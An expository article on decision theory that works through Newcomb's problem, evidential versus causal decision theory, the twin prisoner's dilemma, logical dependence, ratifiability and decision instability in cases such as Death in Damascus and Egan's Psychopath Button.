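# Dispositional and ratifiable causal decision theory, and dependence that is logical rather than causal

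## Newcomb's problem and the ways a choice can be tied to other facts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability if she takes the option, adds up the products, and picks an option with the highest total. The words "if she takes the option" have two readings. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that she takes the option. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would occur if she took the option, and counts only what the option would bring about. The two readings nearly always favour the same act in everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because it has good effects. They can favour different acts when something ties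 the act to a fact that the act does not cause.

### Two boxes and two calculations

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and left. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), 99 per cent of his past predictions have been right. The agent knows all of this. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she values money in proportion to its amount.

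| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write P for the agent's credences (her degrees of belief), S for a possible state of the world and u for the value of an outcome. EDT ranks an act A by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the possible states and P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the probability of the million is 0.99. If she takes two, it is 0.01. Hence

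V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT recommends one box by a wide margin, and would still recommend it if the predictor were much less reliable. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calculated how reliable the agent must think the predictor is, on average across her two possible choices, before EDT favours one box. The threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005, only slightly better than chance.

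CDT replaces the conditional probability with something else. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he had written in 1972, proposed the probability of a conditional statement. Let A > S mean "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". The causal formula is then

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S).

The predictor has come and gone, and nothing the agent does now will move the money. So the probability that the million would be there if she took one box equals the probability that it would be there if she took two, and both equal her present credence that it is there. Call that credence p:

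U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. An agent who follows this reasoning and trusts the predictor will expect him to have foreseen her choice, so her p will be about 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes, the same figure EDT gives. The theories differ on the value of taking one box, which is $990,000 under EDT but $10,000 under CDT, because CDT calculates it using her current p.

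The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes one of the causal alternatives to Stalnaker's formula, David Lewis's version, which puts the causal information into the states. Lewis defines a dependency hypothesis, K, as a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. An act's expected utility is then Σ P(K) · u(K & A), with credences in K that do not vary with the act. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses: the million is there whatever she does, or it is missing whatever she does. Taking two boxes has the same $1,000 advantage as before.

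### Dominance

A shorter argument for taking both boxes uses no probabilities. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. In the table above, two-boxing beats one-boxing by $1,000 in each column. An agent should not choose a dominated option, so she should take both boxes.

Without some restriction, though, this principle leads to bad choices. Consider a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. She is wrong because studying raises her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning works only when the states are independent of the acts, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* says the whole dispute is about what "independent" means. If the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, the two-boxer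 repeats the student's error, because a full box is far more probable given one-boxing. If causal independence is enough, the argument for taking both boxes holds.

Nozick considered the probabilistic restriction and rejected it, for a reason he repeated in comments printed in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In his example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The other did not carry the gene. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he is going to die young. Suppose he picks baseball anyway, because an academic career would be evidence of the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The son's choice is evidence about who his father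 is, but does not affect it. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning still holds when act and state are merely probabilistically connected, and fails only if the act affects the state.

He did not think that this settled Newcomb's problem. He warned that a clear case cannot force a verdict on an unclear one, because whatever makes the second case less clear might also affect what one should do. Anyone who argues from the parallel must therefore explain why Newcomb's problem seems harder than the gene case, and the explanation must give no reason for the verdicts to differ. Much of the later literature tries to provide such an explanation or to show that no one can.

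*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives another argument for taking both boxes, in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would say, but EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

One-boxers answer that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers accept this. Stalnaker says that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not get the million, but has no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not the facts. On this view, one-boxers are rich because they were offered better options. Many people find that unconvincing when the only goal in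 the story is money. According to the count Gardner printed, 89 of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed ways to cheat or objected to the set-up.

### Causal graphs and intervention

Much of the recent work draws these problems as causal graphs, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. Newcomb's problem has two chains that start and finish at the same place:

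predisposition → act → payoff

predisposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

"Predisposition" stands for whatever about the agent, before she chooses, both leads her to choose as she does and allows the predictor to foresee her choice. There is no arrow between the act and the prediction. They are correlated because the predisposition causes both.

An agent can use such a graph in two ways to work out what follows from one-boxing. She can condition on the act, treating it as something she has learned and revising every probability it bears on, including those upstream. One-boxing is evidence of a one-boxing predisposition, which makes it likely that the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled the opaque box. Or she can intervene on the act, setting it from outside. In the graph, this means deleting the arrows that run into the act, fixing its value, and recalculating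 only what lies downstream. With the arrow from predisposition to act gone, the act carries no information about the prediction, and the probability of a full box stays at p.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this contrast to define the two theories. With E for expected value, EDT picks the act a that maximises

E[U | A = a],

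and CDT picks the act that maximises

E[U | do(A = a)],

where "do" marks an intervention. If the agent has observed something relevant before choosing, both formulas condition on the observation as well. For Newcomb's problem they return the numbers already given, because P(full | one box) is 0.99 while P(full | do(one box)) and P(full | do(two boxes)) are both p.

The two formulas also require different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the quantities EDT needs could be estimated by watching similar agents face the boxes and recording what they chose and what they won. CDT needs the equivalent of a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns one box or two by lot and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. Two-boxers would finish $1,000 ahead on average in the trial but far behind in the observational study. An agent who is making up her own mind is in neither study.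 Her choice comes from her predisposition rather than an experimenter's lottery, and much of the dispute is over whether she should still evaluate it as if it had been imposed from outside.

### A twin in place of the predictor

Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem does not need a predictor, and that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Two players in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player therefore earns an extra $1,000 by defecting, and gets the million if and only if the other player cooperates, which she cannot affect.

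That is the table for the two boxes, with "the other player cooperates" in place of "the million is in the box". Newcomb's problem also includes a prediction, but Lewis observes that nobody has to make one, in advance or at all. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict the agent's choice and that her choice does not affect. The obvious candidate is a simulation, in which one builds a replica of her, puts it in a replica of her situation, and sees what it does. Another person in the same situation is already a replica of sorts, and even a rather poor replica can meet the 0.5005 threshold.

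In the sharpest version, the other player is an exact replica. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, each player can see that the other runs identical source code, and can find out what the code does here only by working through the decision. EDT recommends cooperating, since a cooperator can expect her twin to cooperate too, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. CDT recommends defecting, because if q is the agent's credence that her twin cooperates, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, for every q. Two players who follow CDT therefore get $1,000 each. Lewis accepts CDT's recommendation no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

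### Cause, common cause and mathematics

An act can be tied to another fact in at least three ways, and the twin case is useful because it is not obvious which one applies.

The most obvious tie is causal, as when studying raises the student's chance of passing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays. If the display had been different, she would have written something different. Every theory discussed so far takes causal ties into account.

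A choice can also be tied to another fact because the two share a cause. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns numbers to the case. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs her 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. EDT, applied directly, scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1 whether or not she has the gene. EDT's defenders reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that if the gene works by producing a desire, an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence, and acting on it gives her no more. EDT would then recommend smoking too. Hardly anyone thinks it sensible to abstain for the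 sake of the news, whether or not this reply covers every such case.

The last kind of tie is mathematical. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, and someone who sees one display can be nearly sure of the other. The displays agree because both machines compute the same sum, and the sum has one answer. They would agree even without a common cause in the history that calculators on Earth share. Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine that one of the calculators is on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. It would still display the same answer. This is called logical dependence, in which both facts follow from a single mathematical fact and neither causes the other. It differs from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had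 the one in Paris been green.

The twin fits either of the last two descriptions. Her program and the agent's have a common origin, and an intervention on the compiled program in one player's machine would leave the other machine running as before. MacDermott and colleagues draw this as a graph with the shared source code as the common cause. In a second graph, the intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it occurs, so the twin's choice is downstream of the intervention. Newcomb's predictor can also be described in both ways if he works by running an accurate model of the agent. The logical reading is hard to interpret because a program's output on a given input could not have been different. It is unclear what it means to suppose that it was, and nobody knows how to discover by experiment what would follow. But this reading offers a way to distinguish the boxes from the gene,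 as Nozick demanded, because the predictor's model reaches its answer by working through the agent's own reasoning and a gene does not.

EDT gives weight to all of these ties, and CDT only to the causal one. So EDT seems to go wrong in the gene case, and CDT seems to go wrong in the twin case, at least to those who would cooperate with a copy of themselves. A theory that counts only causal consequences might still account for common causes and logical dependence by changing what it evaluates or what it supposes. One proposal keeps the causal formula but requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it is still at least as good as every alternative, supposing the agent has decided on it. Policy-based CDT applies the formula to the policy that produces the act. Functional decision theory (FDT) goes further and treats logical ties as relevant in themselves. The Newcomb graph gives the causal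 theorist some hope, because the predisposition is upstream of the prediction and a million dollars may be among the predisposition's effects. The twin case is harder because no causal arrow runs from one player's program to the other's.

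## Ratifiability and why it still recommends two boxes

Richard Jeffrey developed the best-known version of EDT. He ranked acts by their evidential value V, which he called desirability, and deliberately left causation out of the theory. Newcomb's problem embarrassed him because he came to think the two-boxers were right. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed ratifiability as an additional test, with the slogan "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." The agent imagines that she has decided on an option, works out what she would then believe, and uses those beliefs to compare that option with the others.

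### Decisions and slips

Jeffrey's test requires that an agent can decide on an act and then fail to perform it. If she were certain that she would take one box, she would give taking two boxes probability zero. The probability of a full box given that she takes two would then be undefined, so EDT could not compare the options. Jeffrey therefore has her suppose only that she has *decided* on one box. She might have a stroke before she carries out the decision, or someone might slip her a drug that makes her do the opposite. A change of mind does not count, because the decision is supposed to be final. She can be nearly sure of doing what she decided and still ask what she should believe if she did something else.

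Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, put the definition into symbols. Write d(A) for the decision to do A. The evidential value of an act B, given that decision, is

V(B | d(A)) = Σ P(S | B & d(A)) · u(B, S),

and A is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense if and only if

V(A | d(A)) ≥ V(B | d(A)) for every alternative B.

When B differs from A, the probability P(S | B & d(A)) describes what the agent would infer from a slip.

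For the causal version, let K range over states that the act does not influence and that, together with the act, settle what the agent gets. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that she does A as

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K),

and A is causally ratifiable if and only if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

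She evaluates every option using the probabilities of the states conditional on her doing A. She never has to condition on B, so this definition works without slips. As Skyrms points out, U(A | A) is V(A), the ordinary evidential value of A. The causal test therefore compares the evidential value of A with the causal value of its rivals.

Philosophers introduced the two versions to repair different theories. Jeffrey wanted EDT to give the causal theorist's answers without using causal concepts, and the only new notion he needed was a decision separate from the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the causal version to Paul Weirich and William Harper, who proposed it in the mid-1980s. The causal version addresses a weakness in CDT, which evaluates all the options with the same credences and so ignores the evidence each option would provide about its own results. For instance,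 an assassin might know that pulling the trigger would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim, and ratifiability requires him to take that evidence into account.

### The million, once she has decided

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor is 99 per cent reliable about what people decide, and that an agent's failure to carry out her decision reveals nothing about what he predicted. If the agent supposes that she has decided on one box, her credence that the opaque box contains the million rises to 0.99. If she supposes that she has decided on two, it falls to 0.01. Under each supposition, she uses the resulting credence to evaluate both acts.

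| Supposed decision | Credence in the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking two boxes yields $1,000 more in both rows. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but one-boxing is not, because an agent who had settled on one box would expect to gain by also taking the other. Skyrms's formula gives the same figures if the 99 per cent applies to acts.

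The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. With Lewis's payoffs, the figures are the same as those in the table, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million. In Jeffrey's version, each prisoner serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose a prisoner has decided to stay silent and is therefore nearly sure that his twin will too. He expects to serve about one year if he stays silent and almost no time if he confesses. If he has instead decided to confess, he expects to serve about four years if he confesses and about ten if he stays silent. Confessing is better whichever he has decided, provided that a slip on his part is no sign of a slip on his twin's.

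Skyrms also shows that some agents can expect to make a ratifiable choice without aiming at one. One such agent knows that she will learn something before she chooses, update on it and then maximise causal expected utility, and she knows which act each possible finding would lead her to choose. The finding could be the result of deliberation. Any act she might choose is best given each of the findings that would lead to it. It is therefore also best given that one of those findings turns up, which amounts to the supposition that she chooses it. Since only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, she must start with zero credence that she will take one box, which leaves EDT's value for one-boxing undefined. The conflict between EDT and CDT disappears for her, but only because she already knows that she follows CDT.

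### Why a stronger correlation makes no difference

The result does not depend on Newcomb's numbers. Let K₁, …, Kₙ be states of which exactly one obtains and none of which the act causally affects. Suppose that B is strictly better than A in every one of them, so that u(B, Kᵢ) > u(A, Kᵢ) for each i, and that the agent gives A some positive probability. Then

U(B | A) − U(A | A) = Σ P(Kᵢ | A) · [u(B, Kᵢ) − u(A, Kᵢ)].

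The probabilities on the right are never negative and add up to 1, and each difference in brackets is positive, so the sum is positive. Therefore U(B | A) is greater than U(A | A), and A is not ratifiable.

The correlation between act and state enters this formula only through P(Kᵢ | A), which is the same for both options. A more reliable predictor shifts probability from one state to another, but B does better in all of them. In Newcomb's problem every bracket equals $1,000, so the difference is $1,000 even if the predictor never makes a mistake. The argument still holds if d(A), or any other evidence the agent might consider, replaces A in the conditional probabilities. A dominated option can be ratifiable only if it is weakly dominated, meaning that it is worse in some states and equal in the rest. It can then be ratifiable if the agent, supposing that she chooses it, is certain that none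 of the states in which it is worse obtains.

The proof evaluates both options with the same probabilities, which requires causal independence. The student with an exam could not do this, because the confidence she gains in passing when she supposes she will study does not apply to the option of not studying.

When no option dominates, ratifiability can disagree with CDT's ordinary recommendation. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) discusses an example from Ellery Eells and Harper in which an accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose option C.

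| | C forecast | C not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If she supposes that she chooses A, she expects that he did not forecast C, and B looks better. If she supposes that she chooses C, she expects that he did, and A looks better. Only B is ratifiable. Yet CDT recommends B only if her present credence that he forecast C is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2 it recommends C, and above 1/2 it recommends A. Eells and Harper think that B is the right answer and that CDT must be supplemented to reach it. Armendt thinks CDT needs no such change, because the correct choice is the one with the highest causal expected utility given what the agent now believes. It is welcome, but not required, that she would remain happy with that choice. If deliberating gives her new evidence, she should use it, but CDT already allows for that. The dispute seems to depend on intuitions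 about cases like this one, and some problems have no ratifiable option.

### When slips are evidence

No similar proof works for Jeffrey's own version. In V(B | d(A)), the probability of a state is conditional on B as well as on the decision, so the probabilities can differ from one option to another. Whether they do depends on what a slip, doing B after deciding on A, would indicate about the state.

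Jeffrey reported the case that exploits this and credited it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably affect his twin in the same way. The first prisoner imagines that he has decided to confess. If he carries out the decision, his twin probably confesses too, and he serves four years. If something keeps him silent, it has probably silenced his twin as well, and he serves one year. Silence now looks better, so confessing is not ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense. Silence is ratifiable, because a prisoner who had decided on it would take an accidental confession as a sign that his twin was confessing too. Jeffrey was still sure that confessing was the right choice.

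Newcomb's problem has the same variant, in which the predictor foresees what the agent will actually take, slips included. If she decides on one box but ends up taking both, the predictor has probably foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. Both rows of the earlier table then become $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, which are EDT's original figures. One-boxing therefore passes Jeffrey's test, but it still fails the causal test by $1,000.

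Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is very plausible, because a stroke or a passing truck does not usually hit two prisoners at once. Eells and Elliott Sober go further and argue that an agent who takes her problem to be suitable for rational choice should regard the direction of any slip as random. If she thinks that her act will match the state however she deliberates, a theory of rational choice is of little use to her. Armendt replies that correlated slips rarely make deliberation so ineffective. An agent's decisions can be effective nearly all the time, and well worth making carefully, while the rare failures are still evidence about her twin. Armendt's reply seems right, and the counterexample needs only these rare correlated failures.

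Sobel also offers a case in which informative slips are natural. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn to buy, and that he will go for some only if the signal influences him. Suppose he has decided to stay in his seat. If he then found himself walking to the lobby, he would infer that the signal had worked on him and that there was popcorn. Going therefore looks better than staying even on the supposition that he has decided to stay, so staying is not ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, while going is. But he should still stay, because he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn to buy.

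On the causal definition, both of his options are ratifiable. He expects popcorn if he supposes that he goes and none if he supposes that he stays, so either way he is glad of the option he supposes he takes. Causal ratifiability can supplement expected utility but cannot replace it, because ratifiability alone does not settle which option he should take. CDT's ordinary calculation recommends staying, based on his present credence that the popcorn has run out.

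### Jeffrey's changes of mind

According to Sobel, Jeffrey still thought in 1981 that ratifiability solved the problem, but changed his mind while finishing the second edition. In its preface, Jeffrey claims to give the right solutions in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the aside at the last minute. The book best known for ratifiability therefore included a case that Jeffrey considered a counterexample to it.

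Jeffrey later turned his criticism on the problem itself. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a chapter of an online draft, argued that Newcomb problems "seem ill posed as decision problems" because they specify too many probabilities. In an ordinary decision, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed while the agent deliberates, and the probabilities of the acts move. Newcomb's story also suggests how probable each act is given each state. Together these fix the odds of the acts themselves:

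P(one box) / P(two boxes) = [P(one box | full) · P(full | two boxes)] / [P(two boxes | full) · P(full | one box)].

If the agent thinks the prediction is 99 per cent reliable in both directions, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1. Her odds must stay even, and deliberation cannot change them. Jeffrey compared such an agent to a smoker who accepts the gene hypothesis and is really finding out what his genes have already committed him to. He thought desirability was an adequate guide to all genuine decisions if these cases were excluded.

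This seems too quick. EDT's calculation uses only the probability of a full box given each act, and a version of the problem can specify those two numbers and leave the rest open. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, objects on different grounds. He argues that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation by making up her mind. She can therefore regard her choice as free, and Newcomb's problem remains a genuine decision and a counterexample to EDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jeffrey still conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not always make EDT agree with CDT, and it reports Joyce's argument that the reasons for wanting a ratifiable choice are themselves causal. Van Fraassen's case supports Joyce, since the test that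 gives the causal verdict there is the one that includes causal independence as a condition.

The causal test treats a decision as evidence about the world. In the Newcomb table, supposing a decision to take one box raises the value of both acts by $980,000, because the decision is evidence that the predictor foresaw it. The test then compares the two acts within that row, holding the evidence fixed. A one-boxer wants to compare the $990,000 in the first row with the $11,000 in the second, because she thinks the prediction would have been different if she had decided differently. Ratifiability lets her use her decision as evidence of which row she is probably in, but does not treat the decision as determining the row.

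## Deliberation and choices that undermine themselves

Newcomb's problem has a ratifiable option because one act dominates the other, but a problem without a dominant act may have none. The standard example is an old story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in their 1978 paper on CDT, and that Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares later used to argue for FDT. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he will live if he and Death end up in different cities. Death has already chosen a city, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be.

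Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the prediction be 99 per cent reliable. If the man supposes that he has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and leaving is worth 9.9. If he supposes that he has decided to leave, these values are reversed. So neither city is ratifiable. At any given moment, CDT still recommends the city where he thinks Death is less likely to be. But once he leans towards that city, he has evidence that Death is waiting there, and the other city looks better. Philosophers call this decision instability.

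The two cities are equally dangerous, so one could say that his choice hardly matters. Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, from a 2007 paper of counterexamples to CDT, is harder to dismiss. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die. He is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He thinks it very unlikely that he is one, and pressing would not make him one. Under CDT, given his present credences, he should press. Egan thinks he plainly should not, because pressing would be strong evidence that the button will kill him.

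| | Paul is not a psychopath | Paul is a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −100 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he does not. If p is his current credence that he is one, then

U(press) = 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

Supposing that he refrains, p is 0.01 and pressing is worth 8.9, so he would rather press. Supposing that he presses, p is 0.9 and pressing is worth −89, so he would rather refrain. Again, neither option is ratifiable.

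Causal decision theorists disagree about how much this shows. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan judges the case using a description of Paul's situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses. He concludes that the case is not a counterexample, but grants that CDT can recommend acts that look worse than their alternatives once the agent has decided on them. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are her intentions, a view he finds plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Egan's complaint applies only to versions of CDT without a ratifiability test, but concedes that the test gives Paul no guidance when neither option passes.

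### Deliberating until nothing changes

Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process that changes the agent's beliefs as it goes along. Paul starts with some credence x that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath depends on it:

p = 0.9x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.89x.

He uses p to calculate the causal expected utility of each act. He then calculates the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by his credences in the acts. This is what he expects to get if he acts on his present inclinations. He raises his credence in any act that looks better than the status quo and lowers his credence in the others. The change in x changes p, so he has to recalculate.

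In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Skyrms considers several rules for the size of the adjustment. One of them, which he adapted from the game theorist John Nash, is

new P(A) = [k · P(A) + G(A)] / [k + Σ G(B)].

Here G(A) is the amount by which A's utility exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not, and the sum runs over all the acts. The number k measures how cautiously the agent adjusts.

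Suppose k is 100 and Paul starts at x = 0.5. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.455, which makes pressing worth about −40 and the status quo about −20. Refraining beats the status quo by 20, so x falls to 50/120, or about 0.42. In the next round pressing is worth about −32, and x falls to 0.37. If he starts at x = 0.02 instead, pressing is worth 6.9 and his credence in it rises, first to 0.082 and then to 0.089. From both directions he approaches the point at which pressing and refraining are equally good:

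10 − 110p = 0, so p = 1/11

0.01 + 0.89x = 1/11, so x = 1/11.

Paul's deliberation stops when his credence that he will press is 1/11, about 9 per cent. His credence that he is a psychopath is also 1/11, but only by coincidence, because of the numbers used in the example. In Death in Damascus, the same process ends with a credence of 1/2 in going to each city.

Paul needs the caution to reach the resting point. If k is 1 and his credence in pressing starts at 0.02, it jumps to 0.87, drops to about 0.01, and jumps back to 0.88. It never settles, although the resting point still exists.

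An agent who deliberates can also pass over a ratifiable option. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who may take one of three boxes after a demon with great predictive powers has forecast her choice.

| | Red forecast | Green forecast | Transparent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she treats the demon as infallible, only the transparent box is ratifiable. But if she begins with equal credence in each forecast, red is worth £103.33 and the other two boxes £100, so she leans towards red. That makes green more attractive. If she revises her credences in small steps by Skyrms's rule, she ends up with credence 2/3 in red and 1/3 in green. At that point red and green are each worth £110 and the transparent box is still worth £100, but neither red nor green is ratifiable. An agent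 who committed herself fully at each stage would instead go from red to green to transparent and stop there.

### Acting at the resting point

At x = 1/11 Paul is indifferent, but he still has to press the button or leave it alone. Arntzenius and Joyce agree that he should deliberate to this point before acting, but they disagree about what he has achieved by doing so.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Arntzenius considers decision instability a real problem for CDT and develops "deliberational decision theory" to avoid it. On this theory, deliberation can end in a mixed decision, which is a stable set of credences over the acts. Paul's credences are 1/11 for pressing and 10/11 for refraining. The mixed decision is the state of mind that rational deliberation leads to, and Paul does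 not toss a weighted coin to choose an act. The theory evaluates that state of mind. If Paul then performs an act that he regrets, the regret counts against the act's rationality.

Joyce's 2012 paper, *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives the resting point a more modest role. Joyce holds that an agent should use all the freely available relevant evidence before she chooses, including the evidence that deliberation supplies. At equilibrium she has done so. Pressing and refraining then have the same expected utility, so Paul may do either. Joyce does not think pressing is irrational just because Paul can foresee that he would regret it.

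In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both approaches because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

Their complaint has some force here, because Paul might still press. If he does, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9 and he values what he has done at −89. Egan's readers thought that Paul should not press, even after careful deliberation. Suppose that many people in Paul's position reach equilibrium and one in eleven of them presses. If nine out of ten pressers are psychopaths, the group's average result is −89/11, or about −8.1, while people who simply refuse to press get 0.

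Causal decision theorists can answer that the group average confuses the value of pressing with the kind of person who presses. On the evidence Paul had before acting, he faced a 1 in 11 risk of losing 100 and a 10 in 11 chance of gaining 10, which is a fair bet. Someone who loses a fair bet will regret it but need not have reasoned badly. Paul got the evidence that would have deterred him only by pressing. CDT also no longer recommends that Paul press just because he starts out confident that he is sane, which was the recommendation Egan found absurd.

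This answers the original objection better than the revised one. Paul is supposed to regard pressing as a fair bet while also believing that nine out of ten people who press die. Two-boxers accept something similar, that most people who choose as they do leave with only a thousand dollars, but two-boxing is better than one-boxing whatever the predictor did. Paul has no such argument for pressing.

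Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* considers how risk aversion would combine with the deliberational approach. It uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which an agent can give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. If Paul weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, pressing is worth −100 + 110(1 − p)². He becomes indifferent when p is about 0.047, which puts his credence in pressing at about 0.04. He is less likely to press than he would be without risk aversion, but deliberation still does not rule it out.

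### Degrees of ratifiability

Another approach is to ask how badly each option fails. J. Dmitri Gallow (2020) and David James Barnett, in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), proposed a measure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for a choice between two options. The degree of ratifiability of A is

U(A given A) − U(B given A),

and the rational preference is for the option with the higher degree. An option is ratifiable in the ordinary sense if its degree is zero or more. For Paul, pressing scores −89 − 0 = −89 and refraining scores 0 − 8.9 = −8.9. He would regret either choice, but he would regret pressing ten times as much, so he should refrain. This is the answer most people wanted, and it comes without a resting point or a one in eleven chance of disaster. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000, so the measure still recommends both boxes.

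The measure also ranks options when more than one is ratifiable. Suppose two people each get 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Both acts are ratifiable. If each person is certain that the other will choose as she does, *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1.

Jack Spencer (2023) objects that graded ratifiability sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than any alternative, given the information that taking it provides. Sobel's man in the cinema, who believes that he will go for popcorn only if he has received a hidden signal that there is some, seems to be an example. Suppose popcorn is worth 10 and the walk costs 1. Given that he goes, going is worth 9 and staying 0, so going scores 9. Given that he stays, staying is worth 0 and going −1, so staying scores 1. Going therefore scores higher, even though he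 is nearly certain that the walk would be wasted. The measure ignores how likely he is to be in either situation, which is harmless in Paul's case but not here, because the man should base his choice on that likelihood.

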